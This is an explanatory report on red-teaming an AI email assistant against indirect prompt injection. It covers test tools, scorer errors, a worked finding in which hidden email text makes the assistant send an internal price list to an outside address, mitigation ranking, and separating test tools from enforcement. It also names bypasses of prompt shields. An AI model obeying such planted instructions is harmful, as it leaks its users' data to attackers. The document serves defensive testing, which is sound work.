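A red team could write and send each test email by hand, but automated tools can send hundreds. One of these is PyRIT, an open-source tool from Microsoft. In its documentation, Microsoft describes PyRIT as a set of parts that testers can swap and combine. In a test of the mail assistant, they would work roughly as follows:

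1. A dataset supplies the attacker's goals and some starting texts, here requests to send the price list to an outside address.
2. An attack module chooses what to send next. Converters can rewrite the text first, for example by paraphrasing it or turning it into a Word document.
3. The tool delivers the text to a target. For an indirect injection, it first puts the text where the assistant will find it, such as a test mailbox, and then asks the assistant for a summary.
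4. A scorer decides whether the attack reached its goal. The tool stores the conversation and the verdict.

PyRIT has no built-in way to model an agent's tool use, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming*. The firm's testers would therefore probably have to write their own check of whether the assistant sent the file.

Testers could easily get the third step wrong by pasting the supplier's email straight into the model's prompt, which would test the assistant without its shield. *AI security testing*, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), advises testers to send attacks through the same route as real untrusted data, including its filters, and to use the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as the live system.

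### What garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo report

garak, a scanner from the chip maker Nvidia, writes three files: a full record of the run, an HTML summary and a log of the successful attacks. garak's *Reporting* describes no field for mitigations. It does describe grades from 1 to 5, both absolute and relative to other systems tested recently. A mail assistant could get a good relative grade and still leak files, if most of the others leaked more.

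By default, garak adds a confidence interval when it has at least 30 results. In an example from garak's *Reading the results*, 17 of 20 outputs passed, for a failure rate of 15%. With so few outputs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 36%, which a reader couldn't tell from the 15% alone.

PyRIT keeps its results in a database and can print a summary. The sample summary in Microsoft's *Benchmark Scenarios* shows 24 attack results and a 25% success rate, but no severity or mitigations. It also contains a notice that nobody has officially evaluated this scorer configuration, which is useful to know before relying on the 25%.

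Promptfoo, which OpenAI has announced it will acquire, goes further in its commercial edition. According to Promptfoo's *Remediation Reports*, the software generates a list of fixes after each scan and ranks them by impact and effort. Each fix comes with instructions, code examples, an estimated timeframe and a list of the weaknesses it addresses.

| Tool | Main output | Lists mitigations? | Ranks them? | Connects to a blocking product? |
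|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Run record, HTML summary, log of successes | None described | No | None described |
| PyRIT | Stored results, printed summary | None in the sample | No | None described |
| Promptfoo Enterprise | Risk scores, remediation report | Yes | By impact and effort | Yes |

Promptfoo's *Adaptive Guardrails* describes a blocking product that generates filtering rules from red-team findings. Other security vendors also combine red-teaming with blocking. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming using Attack Library Report* describes reports that suggest settings for runtime security policies alongside other fixes.

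### Why people have to check the scorer

All these results depend on the scorer. According to *Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026), PyRIT's first scorers looked for fixed text, such as a password or the word "Sorry". The judge models that replaced many of them sometimes counted off-topic or harmless replies as harmful, and missed harmful content that came with disclaimers and polite wording. A false success can also hide a real weakness, because PyRIT ends a multi-turn attack as soon as the scorer reports success.

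Microsoft's red team and outside experts therefore labelled several hundred responses by hand. Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* compares scorers' results with those labels. One scorer uses GPT-4o and counts every response that isn't a refusal as a success. Another asks GPT-4o whether the response meets a stated condition, usually that the attack achieved its objective. The published percentages correspond to 395 responses, 191 of which people had labelled as successes. The table shows the counts calculated from those percentages.

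| Who or what scored the responses | Successes counted | Wrongly counted | Missed | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 191 | – | – | 48% |
| GPT-4o, any response that isn't a refusal | 241 | 58 | 8 | 61% |
| GPT-4o, stated condition | 151 | 17 | 57 | 38% |

The same responses would give a success rate of 61% or 38%, depending on the scorer. These responses concerned harmful content such as hate speech, so the error rates may differ for prompt injection. The refusal scorer would be a particularly bad choice for the mail assistant. An assistant that ignores the hidden request and summarises the email hasn't refused anything, so the scorer would count its correct behaviour as a successful attack.

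A fixed check of the test server's outgoing mail is more reliable, for the same reason that AgentDojo checks its simulated accounts. A judge that reads only the assistant's reply might record that the price list was sent because the assistant said so, even though no message went out. But the fixed check can also be wrong. If it looks for an attached file, it will miss a message with the prices copied into the text.

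A tester should therefore read every apparent success and at least a sample of the failures. Suppose the check finds 18 successes and 182 failures, and a tester reads 50 of the failures and finds no mistakes. There could still be about nine missed successes among the 182, which would raise the total from 18 to 27. In a test this small, reading all 200 results is worthwhile.

A confidence interval doesn't replace checking the scorers. garak adjusts its intervals for a detector's error rates when they are known, and otherwise treats the detector as perfect. According to garak's *Detector Quality Metrics*, not all of its detectors have been evaluated. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) compared garak, PyRIT and two other scanners and found them unreliable at detecting successful attacks, though the tools have changed since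 then.

When a tester overrules the scorer, the report should keep both verdicts. Palo Alto Networks' exports contain the original verdict, the correction, the name of the person who made it and the time.

### One finding, written out

Suppose the firm has added a prompt shield to the mail assistant, and its red team tests the assistant again. The team writes the hidden request in 20 different ways and sends each version ten times, for 200 attempts. The price list gets out 18 times. A complete finding might look like this:

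| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Hidden text in an outside email can make the assistant send an internal file to a stranger |
| Configuration tested | Copy of the live assistant on 5 October 2026, with the same model version, system prompt, shield threshold and tools, and an ordinary employee's permissions. Outgoing mail needs no approval. |
| Attack class | Indirect prompt injection, single email, no feedback to the attacker |
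| Impact | The current price list reached an outside address. The employee saw only a normal summary. The team did not try to obtain other files, but the assistant can open everything the employee can. |
| Evidence | 18 successes in 200 attempts (9%). The shield stopped 120 attempts, the model ignored the request in 62, and the assistant sent the file in 18. In 50 runs with the same email but no hidden request, it sent nothing. A tester read all 250 transcripts and mail logs. |
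| Root cause | While summarising outside mail, the assistant can open internal files and send them to any address. |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval of 5.8% to 13.8% for these attempts. Four of the 20 versions produced all 18 successes. Not tested: images, attachments, other languages, attacks revised after each failure. |
| Candidate mitigations | Four, listed separately with their costs and known bypasses |
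| Owner | Manager of the mail system |
| Status | Open. Nobody has changed the live system. |
| Retest | After any change: the same 20 versions, 20 new ones, and 200 ordinary tasks |

Anyone with the 18 successful emails could repeat the attack, so the team should store them where only the people working on the fix can read them.

The evidence field includes the number of attempts stopped at each point, so the firm can see more than the overall success rate of 9%. The shield missed 80 of the 200 attempts, and nothing stopped the assistant once it tried to send the file. A control on the sending tool could therefore have prevented all 18 successes.

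The root cause is a permission that the firm can change. The model also followed a hidden instruction, but that happens in every successful injection, so naming it as the cause wouldn't help the firm choose a fix.

A finding should list what the team did not test, because a reader may otherwise assume the untested areas are safe. OWASP treats these gaps as findings in their own right. It also asks for reproduction rates instead of a single pass or fail, since a model may respond differently to the same text each time.

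### How much 18 successes in 200 attempts can tell the firm

The interval in the finding comes from the Wilson formula, a standard way to estimate the uncertainty of a proportion:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.09), n is the number of attempts (200), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 5.8% to 13.8%.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, which they aren't. The shield gives identical texts the same score, so the 120 attempts it stopped were 12 of the 20 versions, each tried ten times. All the successes came from four of the remaining eight versions. The firm has learned much more about these texts than about other ways of writing the request, so the interval is too narrow.

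garak offers a second measure, called hit@k, which shows how often at least one of k attempts with the same text succeeds. For the mail assistant, hit@1 is 9%, the same as the overall rate. hit@10 is 20%, because four of the 20 versions worked at least once. Treating each version as one observation gives an interval of about 8% to 42% for that figure.

The report should give both the 20% and the 9%. The 20% matters more when an attacker can send the same email repeatedly. The 9% is closer to the risk from a single email, provided that real attackers write texts similar to the team's.

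Some tools combine the success rate with other information in a single score. Promptfoo's *Risk Scoring* adds up to 4 points for impact, up to 4 for the success rate and up to 2 for how easily a person could carry out the attack. If r is the success rate of an easy attack, and r is above zero, the score is

impact + (1.5 + 2.5r) + 1.5 × (0.8 + 0.2r) + (0.1 + 0.4r)

With a success rate of 9%, the mail assistant's finding would score 7.1 if its impact counts as critical (4 points) and 6.1 if it counts as high (3 points). Promptfoo's documentation supports both ratings. It gives data exfiltration as an example of a critical impact, but a worked example rates data exfiltration through prompt injection as high. Promptfoo suggests fixing a weakness within one to two weeks if it scores 7.1, but within 30 to 90 days if it scores 6.1.

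The success rate affects the score less. If it fell from 9% to 0.5%, the critical score would fall only from 7.1 to 6.8. This is reasonable for a serious weakness, and OWASP likewise warns against dismissing rare outcomes with a high impact. But a firm can't tell from the score whether a partial fix has worked, so it also needs the number of successes and attempts.

### A list of mitigations that the owner can use

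A generic report would recommend strengthening the system prompt, validating inputs, filtering outputs and applying least privilege. This advice is sensible, but it would fit almost any assistant. The manager of the mail system couldn't tell from it which change would have stopped the 18 messages, or how that change would burden the staff.

The table shows a more useful list for the same finding. It uses the false-alarm and approval figures from the earlier examples.

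| Mitigation | Step it interrupts | Type | Cost | Known bypasses | How to verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the sending tool from tasks that read outside mail | Tool call | Deterministic | Staff need a separate request to send a reply | Data can still leave through images, links or calendar invitations | Call the tool directly during a summary task and check that the software refuses |
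| Hold files for new outside addresses until an employee approves | Tool call | Deterministic hold, but a person decides | About 25 minutes of staff time a day | Tired employees, hidden data in a draft | Include test messages with the wrong file and count how many employees reject |
| Lower the shield's threshold | Before the model | Probabilistic | About 3,200 more false alarms a day | Altered characters, encoded text, adaptive attacks | Test new attack texts and a sample of the firm's ordinary mail |
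| Mark outside text with Spotlighting | Prompt | Probabilistic | Little computing time, possibly worse summaries | Adaptive attacks | Repeat the attacks with new versions and compare summaries of harmless mail |

Removing the tool best addresses the root cause, and the test results support it because all 18 successful attempts needed the tool. The two probabilistic mitigations might stop the four successful versions and still miss the next one.

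A ranking by impact and effort could produce a different order. Promptfoo recommends starting with high-impact, low-effort changes. Editing the system prompt takes a few minutes, so it would come first if the software rated its impact as high. The documented fields don't include known bypasses or whether a fix is probabilistic, so the manager would have to find these out separately before accepting the ranking.

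The same edition of Promptfoo has a button that generates a stronger system prompt, which the user can test against the scan results. This is a useful first check but, as with retrained judges, the manager should also ask for results on texts that were not used to write the prompt.

Testers can check controls on tools without a language model. OWASP recommends sending prepared tool calls directly to the software that checks permissions. If that software allows a call that emails a file during a summary task, the control has failed, even if the model never attempted such a call in 200 trials.

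### What a clean retest proves

Suppose the manager removes the sending tool from summary tasks, and the red team repeats its 200 attempts without a single success. If each attempt still had a 1.5% chance of success, 200 failures in a row would happen about 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.015)^200 ≈ 0.05

The upper bound on the attack success rate is about 1.5% at 95% confidence, or 1.9% with the slightly more cautious two-sided Wilson interval. At a rate of 1.5%, an assistant that receives 10 injections a day would still face about 55 successful attacks a year. The team would need roughly 3,000 attempts without a success to reduce the bound to 0.1%.

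This bound applies only to attacks like those the team tried. The 200 attempts also used only 20 versions of the request. None of them worked, but up to 14% of similar versions could still work at least once in ten tries. Testing new versions would therefore be more informative than repeating the old ones.

Testing the tool directly gives better evidence about this fix than repeating the attacks does. If the software refuses the call, the repeated attacks mainly confirm that the team has tested the right configuration. A lower shield threshold or a new system prompt cannot be tested directly in this way, so the firm has only the statistics from the attacks.

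The retest should include ordinary work too, because all 200 attacks would also fail against an assistant that can no longer read mail. In the finding above, the team adds 200 ordinary tasks to check whether employees can still get their summaries and send a reply with a separate request.

### Keeping the recommendation apart from the change

The finding on the mail assistant lists four recommendations but no completed changes. Someone who reads it six months later needs to know which of the four the firm chose, when it took effect and whether a retest confirmed it. If the report has only one field for "mitigation", a reader could mistake a suggestion for a control that is already working.

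Established practice in security testing separates recommending fixes from making them. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers recommendations and reporting separately from the remediation that follows. The handbook of CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, also has separate steps for planning, carrying out and verifying a correction, and allows the agency to accept a risk where applicable.

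NIST's OSCAL, a set of machine-readable formats for security assessments, makes this separation. *OSCAL Assessment Layer* describes one model for assessment results and another for the plan of action and milestones. Assessors and automated tools produce the results, which can contain findings, evidence, risks and recommendations. According to NIST, the system's owner typically enters the remaining risks in the plan and tracks them there until they are closed.

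For the mail assistant, the red team would record the 18 successes and the four candidate mitigations in the results. The manager would enter the risk in the plan, choose to remove the sending tool, and set a date. The entry would stay open until the change was live and the retest was complete.

By contrast, SARIF, a standard format for code-analysis results, allows a result to contain proposed fixes as edits to files. A later scan can mark the result as absent, which shows that the tool no longer found the problem, but not whether anyone applied the proposed edit. SARIF also has no standard field for a success rate, so 18 in 200 would have to go into its custom properties.

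A report can use MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, to name the attack class. It can also use LLM01, the prompt injection entry in OWASP's list of the ten main risks for language-model applications. Both offer general mitigations, but neither provides a format for recording what happened on a particular system or whether its owner has fixed the vulnerability.

Information can also get lost when a firm moves results from one program to another. DefectDojo, a program for tracking security weaknesses, can import results from both garak and PyRIT. DefectDojo's *PyRIT* explains that the import creates a high-severity finding for each successful attack but leaves out failed attacks. Results that PyRIT couldn't decide are imported with low severity, and a person needs to read the conversation.

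DefectDojo imports only garak's log of successful attempts, or hits. DefectDojo's *Garak (LLM vulnerability scanner)* says that DefectDojo combines hits from the same test into one finding with a count. It bases the severity on the detector's score, but many detectors match fixed text and give every hit the maximum score of 1.0. The mail assistant's finding would therefore show the 18 hits but not the 200 attempts. An attack that worked 18 times in 20 would look the same, so the red team should add the number of attempts to the finding.

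## Why should the tool that finds a weakness not install the fix?

The red team's tool can find the mail assistant's weakness, rank four mitigations and draft a rule. Letting it activate the rule too would be a small technical step, but several arguments from security practice suggest that the firm should leave activation to someone else.

### What the tool may do

Under this proposal, the tool may attack a test copy of the assistant, rank mitigations, draft a filter rule and estimate the rule's effects. It can't change the live system, so it can't activate the filter, edit the system prompt, adjust the shield's threshold or alter a permission. A person approves each change, and a separate program makes it.

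The manager may approve a draft within minutes, so the process can still be fast. But a tool that installs the rule and informs the manager afterwards breaks the separation, even if the manager can undo the change. The restriction applies only to testing tools, so a prompt shield can still block messages under rules the firm has already approved.

No single standard or study seems to make the whole case for separating finding a weakness from fixing it. The six reasons for doing so come partly from established security practice and partly from the evidence on guardrails. But security practice is mixed. In *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, Scarfone and Mell (2007) accept both systems that only detect attacks on a network and systems that also try to stop them. Some of the products they describe can even trigger the patching of a vulnerable computer.

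### A rule written from one example

All 18 successful attempts on the mail assistant came from four of the red team's 20 versions of the hidden request. Suppose the tool drafts a filter for a phrase that these four share. If the tool then repeats the same 200 attempts, none will succeed, because the filter blocks those four versions and the other 16 never worked. The filter will appear perfect, even though four of the next 20 versions might work as well as the first four did.

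Scarfone and Mell illustrate this problem with a rule that looks for a malicious attachment called "freepics.exe" and misses the same file renamed "freepics2.exe". Peter Garraghan, the head of Mindgard, argues in Help Net Security's *Why security teams cannot rely solely on AI guardrails* that attackers can reword a prompt in an extremely large number of ways. Mindgard sells security testing, so he has a commercial interest in this claim, but the adaptive attacks on published defences support it. Unlike an exact file-name match, though, a retrained classifier can recognise some wordings it has never seen.

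A rule based on one example can also block too much. If the shared phrase is "current price list", the filter will block messages from customers who ask for one. If 40 customers a day sent such messages and two injections used the phrase, the filter would block 20 genuine messages for every attack.

A better tool could write hundreds of variants of the original example, use some to draft the rule and keep the rest for testing. SecPO's results suggest that such a search can help. This is a good answer to the first reason, which is about the quality of the rule. Requiring a manager's approval doesn't solve that problem either if the manager approves a narrow filter after a quick look.

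The approval step gives someone a chance to ask whether the draft rule fixes the whole class of attacks. When Microsoft fixes a reported vulnerability, it also looks for variants of the problem. If the tool installs its rule automatically, the next test may show no successful attacks, and nobody has an obvious reason to ask whether variants would still work.

### Testing one's own fix

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), known as SP 800-53, includes a provision for independent assessors, who should not assess their own work. The provision concerns conflicts of interest among people and organisations, so it may be relevant to the company that sells a testing tool, though not to the tool itself. Promptfoo and Palo Alto Networks sell both red-teaming and blocking products, so a weak retest could make their filters look better than they are.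 This is a reason for an outside check, but it doesn't show that either company tests its filters badly.

Results can be too optimistic even if everyone is honest. Suppose the tool drafts 20 rules, each of which would stop 80% of attacks in the long run, and tests each one on 50 new attacks. Any one rule has about a 4.8% chance of stopping at least 45 of its 50 attacks by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 rules does so is

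1 − (1 − 0.048)^20 ≈ 0.63

The tool would then probably recommend a rule with a measured success rate of 90% or more, although its true rate is 80%. A new test of the chosen rule would, on average, give the true rate.

A check can also share a mistake with the thing it checks. CrowdStrike, a security company, regularly sends new detection rules to its customers' computers. On 19 July 2024, one of these updates crashed Windows machines around the world. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains what happened:

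1. CrowdStrike had defined a type of rule with 21 input fields, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20 values.
2. Earlier rules of this type accepted anything in the last field, so the software never tried to read the missing value.
3. One of the new rules required a particular value there. The validator, a program that checks rules before release, also assumed 21 inputs and passed the rule.
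4. The customers' computers tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

According to its preliminary review, CrowdStrike based the release on tests from March, trust in the validator and the success of four earlier rules of the same type. A red-team tool could fail in a similar way. If its developers assumed that injections arrive in the body of an email, it might write a filter for the body and test it only with text in the body. The filter would pass that test but miss an attack in an attachment.

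Unlike the proposal, CrowdStrike's case didn't involve a testing tool installing its own fix, since engineers wrote the rules and a separate program checked them. The outage shows that a second program must also use different assumptions to be an effective check.

The tool that found the weakness is the best one to repeat its own attacks, because it already has the attack texts and the right configuration. Checking the test server's outgoing mail also leaves little room for a biased verdict. But another tester should supply new attacks that the tool did not use to write the rule. A firm without a second tester can at least hide some attack texts from the program that drafts the fix.

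### Who judges the cost of a block?

Because real injections are rare, even an accurate filter can block far more harmless messages than attacks. Suppose a rule prevents s successful attacks a day, each of which would cost the firm L, and wrongly withholds b harmless messages, each at a cost of c. The rule is worth installing if

s × L > b × c

The mail assistant receives 10 injections a day, so a 9% success rate means an average of 0.9 successful attacks a day. A rule that halves the success rate prevents 0.45 attacks a day. If the rule also withholds 100 genuine messages a day, and each one costs the firm $5, the rule costs $500 a day. It is worth installing only if a successful attack costs the firm more than about $1,100.

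The tool can estimate s and b from its tests, but L and c depend on the business. A leaked price list may cost the firm very little if the sales staff send it to any customer who asks, while a leaked payroll file could cost far more. Similarly, delaying an order does more harm than delaying a newsletter. The manager of the mail system can ask the people affected, some of whom may have to accept the loss or delay.

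The CrowdStrike outage is an extreme example of a protective update causing harm. According to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, the faulty version was available for 78 minutes. Doan and Day (2024), in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices*, report that it affected 8.5 million devices. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the Windows machines running CrowdStrike's software to be back online.

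Afterwards, CrowdStrike began releasing updates in stages, to a small group of machines before a larger one. It gave customers more control over when and where they receive these updates, which lets the owners of the machines judge the risk. It also hired two outside companies to review its software.

CrowdStrike's software runs deep inside Windows, where an error can stop the whole computer. A bad mail filter would be much less dramatic, and the manager could simply switch it off. But a missing email is harder to notice than a crashed computer and may be overlooked for weeks.

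Scarfone and Mell recommend starting an intrusion detection system with only a few of its traffic-monitoring programs active and with blocking disabled, because a new system is likely to raise many false alarms. Some products have a simulation mode, which records what the system would have blocked. Radack (2007), in *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems*, adds that administrators can usually enable or disable blocking for each type of alert.

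This advice is old. NIST released a draft revision of the guide in 2012 but later retired it, and says the comments on it no longer apply to the relevant technologies or threats. The guide also concerns systems that watch live traffic, whereas a red-team tool creates its own attacks. The guide's advice on false alarms still applies to a new prompt filter, because the number of harmless messages matters just as much there.

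Waiting for approval also carries a risk, since at 0.9 successful attacks a day, about nine would succeed during a ten-day approval process. The manager could avoid this delay and still make the judgement by deciding in advance which losses and false alarms are acceptable. This is part of the case for automatic response. The delay matters most if attackers are already using the weakness. A red team often finds a weakness before attackers do, although it can't be sure that it has.

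### When the best fix is to remove a permission

All 18 successful attempts needed the assistant's sending tool, so the best fix is to remove that tool from summary tasks.

A program that can only write filters can't make this change. If the firm runs it automatically after every test, it will keep adding filters for each new wording that succeeds. If each filter withholds a different 100 genuine messages a day, ten filters will withhold 1,000. The measured attack success rate may fall each time, but the assistant will still be able to send files to strangers.

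Red Hat warns that guardrails become brittle if the model has broad credentials that are always active. It recommends that the model only propose actions, while the software around it allows or blocks them. Similarly, a red-team tool can list mitigations and leave the live system to enforce them.

Letting the tool change permissions as well would answer the objection to a tool that only writes filters, but it would create a more powerful account. Promptfoo's remediation reports already list several kinds of fixes, so a program could probably recommend removing the mail assistant's sending tool. In many systems, though, an account that can remove a permission can also grant one, so an attacker who took it over could give the assistant access to more files.

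The firm could limit the tool's account to removing permissions. An attacker who controlled the account then couldn't give the assistant new powers, but could still stop staff from using the assistant to send mail. A mistake by the tool could do the same. Even the right removal changes how people work, and the manager can judge better than the tool whether that change is acceptable.

### The tester as a target

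Testing tools need access to sensitive systems, which makes them attractive targets for attackers. In March 2026, attackers altered Trivy, a widely used open-source program that scans software for known vulnerabilities, to steal passwords and other secrets. *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes the attack from the perspective of Aqua Security, Trivy's developer, and Microsoft (2026) independently confirms observing it on affected machines.

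In late February, the attackers exploited a mistake in the project's automated release system to steal a privileged access token, which works like a password for programs. StepSecurity attributes this first theft to an autonomous bot. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some, so the attackers still had access.

On 19 March, they used this access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also changed 76 of the 77 version labels of a component that runs Trivy automatically when developers build software, so firms that requested one of those versions received the attackers' code. It collected secrets such as cloud credentials and then ran the genuine scan, so the results looked normal. The Trivy team identified the attack about three hours after it began, but firms could still download the altered component for roughly another nine hours.

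The stolen credentials helped the attack spread. According to Microsoft, the campaign also reached KICS, another scanner, and LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to language models. In later attacks, the malware used stolen publishing tokens to add malicious code to other packages. Microsoft advises firms not to grant write permissions unless strictly necessary.

Limiting Trivy to read-only access would not have prevented this attack, because the malicious code stole whatever secrets it could read. A red-team tool with read-only access to every employee's mail would also be a valuable target. The firm should therefore give the tool a test copy with invented files and keep real credentials away from it. Removing write access as well prevents an attacker who controls the tool from using it to switch off the shield or give the mail assistant new permissions.

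The tool's reports can also be dangerous. They may contain the 18 emails that hijacked the mail assistant, and the firm might ask another language model to summarise them or turn them into rules. For that model, the report is untrusted text, like any outside email. If the firm also adds real attacks from its mail to the report, an outside attacker can write instructions for the model that reads it. The attacker might hide a request to add their domain to a list of trusted senders, which could succeed if the model can edit the live rules.

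An automated reader should therefore receive only fixed fields, such as the number of successes and an attack class from a short list. FIDES limits what its agent reads in a similar way.

Giving a red-team tool write access adds risk even if firms protect it with logs and limited accounts, as they already do for other automated systems, such as those that release new software. The tool routinely collects text that makes language models misbehave, so it has more opportunities than those systems to pass on an attack. Its privileged account would also give attackers one more thing to steal.

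Aqua's commercial product escaped the attack, and Aqua credits its separate build system and a security review that every new version must pass before entering the product. This explanation supports using a separate approver, although it comes from the company itself. The commercial version also lags behind the open-source one, so the delay alone may have protected it.

### Someone has to answer for the change

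SP 800-53 also has a control on separation of duties, which is meant to reduce the abuse of authorised privileges, according to Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*. For example, the people who administer access control should not also administer audits. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* lists the control for moderate- and high-impact systems, so NIST does not expect it for every system.

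The control assumes that a dishonest employee would have to persuade a second person to help cause harm. If two programs run under the same administrator's account, an attacker who steals its password can compromise both without persuading anyone. Dividing a red-team tool into a "tester" and an "installer" therefore achieves little unless each has its own credentials.

Red Hat recommends treating guardrails like production code, with versions, tests, reviews and monitoring. Scarfone and Mell give similar advice about editing an intrusion detection system's code, because a mistake could stop the system from working. If a new filter hides an important order, the firm needs to know who approved it, on what evidence, and how to reverse it.

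A signature alone does not make anyone accountable. If the tool sends the manager 30 drafts a week and each takes 20 minutes to review, the reviews will take ten hours. A busy manager may start to approve drafts without reading them, and the firm would then be making changes with very little judgement behind them. Grouping related findings would help, since one decision about the sending tool can replace many decisions about individual phrases.

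Accountability doesn't require a person to approve every change. A manager can set the limits of an automatic system and take responsibility for what it does, as with a spam filter that makes thousands of decisions a day. Accountability is therefore a reason to name a responsible person who can refuse or stop changes. The case for reviewing each new rule depends more on the harm a wrong block can do and the risks of write access.

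### Code-repair tools

AI developers have used a similar separation in tools that repair software. In October 2025, OpenAI announced Aardvark, an agent that searches code for weaknesses and attached a proposed patch to each finding for a person to review. Google DeepMind introduced CodeMender the same month and said that its researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it to a software project. Both companies may have changed their procedures since these announcements.

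These examples show that a tool can do most of the repair work without installing the fix. They are weaker evidence that human approval makes systems safer, because the companies may simply have followed custom. Programmers reviewed one another's changes long before AI tools existed.

Code is also easier to review than a prompt filter. A programmer can read the changed lines and run tests that normally give the same answer each time. A filter's effect depends on messages that have not arrived yet, so the manager can learn only a little from reading the rule about how many genuine emails it will stop. The manager also needs results from a trial on real mail.

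### A design with separate roles

The firm can divide the work on the mail assistant among four roles. The important part is which credentials each one holds.

| Role | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team tool | Read the live configuration, attack a test copy, rank mitigations and draft rules | Change the live system or read employees' mail |
| Approver | Accept, amend or reject a proposal | Alter the test results |
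| Enforcement service | Install an approved change, record it and reverse it | Write or approve a change |
| Independent tester | Attack the changed system with new texts and check ordinary tasks | Write or approve the fix being tested |

The red-team tool has read-only credentials for the live configuration so that it can build an accurate copy. It can change anything in the copy, which contains invented mail and files. Its output is advice, so each mitigation in its report stays marked as proposed until someone approves it.

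The manager of the mail system compares the four mitigations and can ask for more tests. If the manager accepts one, the approval should cover the exact text of the change. In the Trivy attack, many firms trusted a version label, and the attackers changed the code behind it. Aqua Security now recommends identifying software by a fingerprint, a value calculated from its contents that changes if anyone alters them. The enforcement service can calculate a rule's fingerprint and block installation unless it matches the one the manager approved.

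The enforcement service is ordinary software and does not need a language model. It would first run a new filter in simulation mode. After a week and 700,000 messages, the manager could see how many emails the filter would have withheld and read a sample of them. The service would then activate the filter for one department before extending it to the whole firm. Removing the sending tool has no false positive rate to measure, but a trial in one department would still show how much the extra request slows people down.

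In a small firm, one person may hold several of these roles. The firm can still use separate accounts, so that someone who steals the tool's password can't approve or install anything. It can also ask an outside tester to examine the most important changes.

After the change, the independent tester runs the retest described in the finding. If the price list still leaks, or employees can no longer send their replies, the finding stays open and the manager decides whether to reverse the change.

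## When should findings flow straight into enforcement?

When red-teaming and enforcement are separate roles, the live mail assistant doesn't change until its manager approves a fix, but attackers can continue in the meantime. If all 10 daily injections use the method the red team found, and 9% succeed, the price list leaks about six times for every week the manager takes to decide.

### Reports that nobody acts on

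Many firms take much longer than a week. Cobalt, which sells penetration tests (authorised attacks on a client's systems), reported in April 2026 that firms had fixed only 38% of the high-risk weaknesses found in language-model applications, the lowest share for any type of application (*One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*). The data covers more than 2,700 organisations, according to Lagonsin (2026), *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report*. An earlier Cobalt article, *The LLM Security Blind Spot*, reported that firms had fixed 21%, compared with 69% of serious findings across all kinds of test.

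Cobalt also gives a half-life for high-risk findings, a measure of how long they stay exploitable. It is 10 days for the best teams and 249 for the slowest. At 0.9 successful attacks a day, the mail assistant would leak the price list about 224 times in 249 days.

An automatic filter would not remove all of these weaknesses. According to Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse*, firms fixed the easy ones first, and many of the others need architectural changes, retraining or work by a supplier. A filter could still stop some attacks while those fixes are under way.

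Airia, which sells a platform for testing and controlling AI systems, argues that a red-team report is "just a document" unless it feeds directly into enforcement. Airia's *How to Turn AI Red Teaming Results into Better Enterprise AI Guardrails* (2026) gives two reasons. First, an AI system may have a new model, prompt or tool by the time someone reads the ticket, so the finding may no longer describe it. Second, security staff understand the risk but often can't configure a guardrail, while engineers can configure one but may block only the attack in the report.

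Both problems are real, and a tool that drafts the exact configuration would help with the second. But in Airia's own product, security teams review and approve the drafts before engineers implement them. Airia mainly complains about slow handovers, which a firm can speed up without removing the approver.

*Mitigating Risk After Red Teaming* (2025), from another vendor, Enkrypt AI, promises a faster process called "click-to-secure", in which the software suggests guardrails from red-team results and the user switches them on. It advertises protection in under a minute. Enkrypt AI's programming interface can also draft a new system prompt from the results, according to its *Generate a guardrail and policy for risk mitigation based on summary*. A person still makes the change, but a minute is too short to find out how many genuine emails a filter will stop.

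### Vassilev's monitor-and-update model

Vassilev reaches a similar conclusion about speed without a product to sell. His practical proposal doesn't depend on his impossibility proof. In a June 2026 release, NIST sets out the three elements of the proposal:

1. Red teams search constantly for new attacks, so that they find them before real attackers do.
2. Developers keep updating the guardrails against the attacks that the red teams discover.
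3. Organisations plan for the attacks that still succeed by limiting their impact and recovering quickly.

Faster updates serve his aim of making attacks too expensive. Suppose an attacker spends $2,000 to find a text that earns $50 a day. The attacker earns $10,000 if the firm blocks the text after 200 days, but only $500, and so loses money overall, if the firm blocks it after 10 days.

Sending findings straight into enforcement works only if each update makes the next attack hard to find, and a filter for one phrase does not do that. Vassilev claims only that adding newly discovered prompts to the rules "may be effective", and he reports no experiment.

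The proposal also does not specify who approves an update. Help Net Security quotes Nancy Wang, 1Password's chief technology officer, who wants every change to a model or prompt to trigger a set of attacks automatically. That would automate the testing, but a manager could still decide what to do with the results.

### Rapid response from a few examples

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a filter can learn a new kind of jailbreak from very few examples. They assumed the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, for instance by checking the model's output. A language model then writes up to 1,000 variants that apply the same strategy to other harmful requests, and the developer uses the variants to update the filter.

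The researchers compared five ways of updating a defence, using six kinds of jailbreak. Retraining the classifier that checks incoming prompts worked best. After one example of each kind, it reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kinds and by 93.6% on altered versions. These results depended heavily on adding model-written variants of the examples to the training data. Without the variants, an average of 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when the model wrote 1,000 for each kind of jailbreak.

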